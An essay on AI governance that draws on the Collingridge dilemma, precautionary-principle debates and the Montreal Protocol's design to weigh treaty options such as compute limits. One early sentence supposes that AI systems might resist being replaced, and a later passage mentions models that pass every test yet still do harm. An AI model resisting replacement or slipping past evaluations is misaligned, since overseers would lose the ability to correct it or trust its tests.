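Lawsuits mostly follow harm, so preventing the worst outcomes requires acting while people are still unsure what will happen. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is hard. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923 to make engines run smoothly, and carmakers then designed engines that needed it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

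This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. AI is an unusual case because people have described its worst dangers early but disagree about whether those descriptions are right. If the pessimists are right, the later stage could also be worse than it was for petrol, because AI systems, unlike a fuel, might resist being replaced.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when the choice turns out to be wrong. That favours a model that runs on its developer's own computers, where the developer can withdraw it, over one whose weights anyone can download. It also favours replacing staff with AI slowly enough that an employer could still reverse the change.

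The precautionary principle is more definite. Governments agreed in the Rio Declaration that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version is fairly modest, because it rules out one excuse for delay without requiring anyone to act. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to show first that it is safe, which no AI developer could do today.

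The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including the precautions it requires, because those carry risks too. Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations after Fukushima and burned more coal instead. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the added air pollution was killing about 1,100 more people a year. Delaying AI could similarly lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

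The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 that strong precaution makes sense when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the worst outcome is realistic and unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. CFC spray cans easily met the last condition, because a pump or a roll-on does nearly the same job. AI clearly meets the first condition. But someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what they could gain from AI, so people who agree on the risk can still disagree about precaution.

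The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a stricter answer in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He wrote that older moral theories dealt with neighbours and the near future because people couldn't do much harm beyond that. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, who can neither complain nor offer anything in return. He modelled our duty to them on a parent's duty to a baby, which comes from the parent's power and the baby's need, not from any fault or bargain. When forecasts conflict, he thought people should give more weight to the bad one. He accepted that people may risk their own lives, but not that anyone may risk humanity's existence to make life better.

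On Jonas's view, no number of cured diseases would justify a real risk of extinction, and the duty to avoid that risk falls mainly on the few companies and governments that could create it. Jonas does not say how small a risk must be before people can ignore it, and almost any major technology might carry some tiny risk of extinction. He also thought a well-meaning dictatorship might be better than a democracy at imposing the necessary sacrifices, which many readers have found alarming. If he was right about technology, the change in kind happened before AI, when people became able to ruin the conditions of life for later generations.

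### How the ozone treaty worked

Governments acted early on the ozone layer. Four years after Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning, the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans. In 1985, countries agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but set no limits. The Antarctic hole became public knowledge that spring, and in September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying research aircraft into the hole to find out what caused it, and published the first results two weeks after the signing.

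The treaty's design mattered at least as much as its date. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose its suppliers or customers. Poorer countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by richer countries covered their extra costs of switching. This roughly followed the polluter-pays principle, since richer countries had released most of the CFCs. Members could also vote to tighten limits on chemicals already in the treaty, without every parliament approving the change. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for richer countries to 1996.

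Every country in the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

The Montreal Protocol has survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had banned, had been rising since 2012. They used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. No comparable instrument lets one country detect a dangerous AI model in another, and governments learn about failures found in testing mostly from the developers.

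### What an AI treaty could control

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's models possible, compared climate change with AI in a Reuters interview in May 2023, soon after he left Google. He said it was easy to recommend that people stop burning carbon to address climate change, but not at all clear what they should do about AI.

The comparison is partly unfair to AI. "Stop building more powerful systems" is as clear as "stop burning carbon", and in October 2025 Hinton himself signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. But people who stop burning coal can get electricity from wind, sunlight or uranium, and there is no similar way to keep most of the benefits of more powerful AI without building it.

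| | CFCs in 1987 | CO2 today | Powerful AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What inspectors can measure** | The gas and the factories' output | The gas and fuel sales | Chips and computing power, but not danger itself |
| **Substitute** | Ready for spray cans, in development for refrigerators | Available for most uses | Specialized programs for some uses |
| **Agreement about the cause** | Strong theory, with the cause of the hole still in doubt | Very strong | Disputed |

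CFCs were harder to regulate in 1987 than people tend to remember, because manufacturers had no finished substitute for the ones in refrigerators. They invested heavily in one once the Montreal Protocol guaranteed that it would sell. A limit on general-purpose agents might likewise encourage narrower tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and doesn't make plans. But such tools couldn't do everything that people want from an agent, and a country that limits agents could fall behind in a military race, which wasn't a risk of replacing CFCs.

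Disagreement about what would cause the harm is a greater obstacle. People who fear misaligned goals want better tests before release, but people who fear gradual disempowerment think a model that passes every test could still do harm. A treaty needs either a rule that helps with both problems or a decision about which one to address.

Some researchers think limiting computing power could reduce the harm from AI, as limiting CFCs helped protect the ozone layer. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that computing power is the easiest part of AI to govern, because large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count chips, and very few companies make the most advanced ones. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, published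 a draft treaty that would ban using more than 10^24 calculations to train a model, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws.

Computing power is a worse measure of potential harm than the quantity of CFCs. Each tonne of a particular CFC does about the same damage, but the same chips can train a weather model or an agent that breaks into computers. A limit on computing power would also become less effective as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by five-sixths each year, a model that needs 100 times the limit today would fit under it in about two and a half years. The draft treaty would also restrict research on such methods, but that research is much harder to monitor than data centres.

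Limits on training would also not affect existing models, which employers could keep using to replace staff. The limits might still give people time to develop better tests, as the first modest cuts in CFCs gave manufacturers time to find substitutes. This would work only if governments could lower the limits quickly, as the Montreal Protocol's members already can by a vote.
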